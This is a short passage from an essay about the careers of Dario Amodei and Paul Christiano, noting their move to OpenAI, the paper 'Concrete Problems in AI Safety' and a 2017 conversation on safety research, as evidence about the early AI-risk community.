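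Their later careers support the defenders less than one might expect, because they did their best-known machine learning work elsewhere, after 2015. By July 2017 Amodei was at OpenAI and had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He told jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that people could do the most valuable safety research in the same way as any other work in machine learning. Christiano also joined OpenAI. Both had been thinking about AI risk for years by then, which counts in favour of the community that took the subject seriously early.
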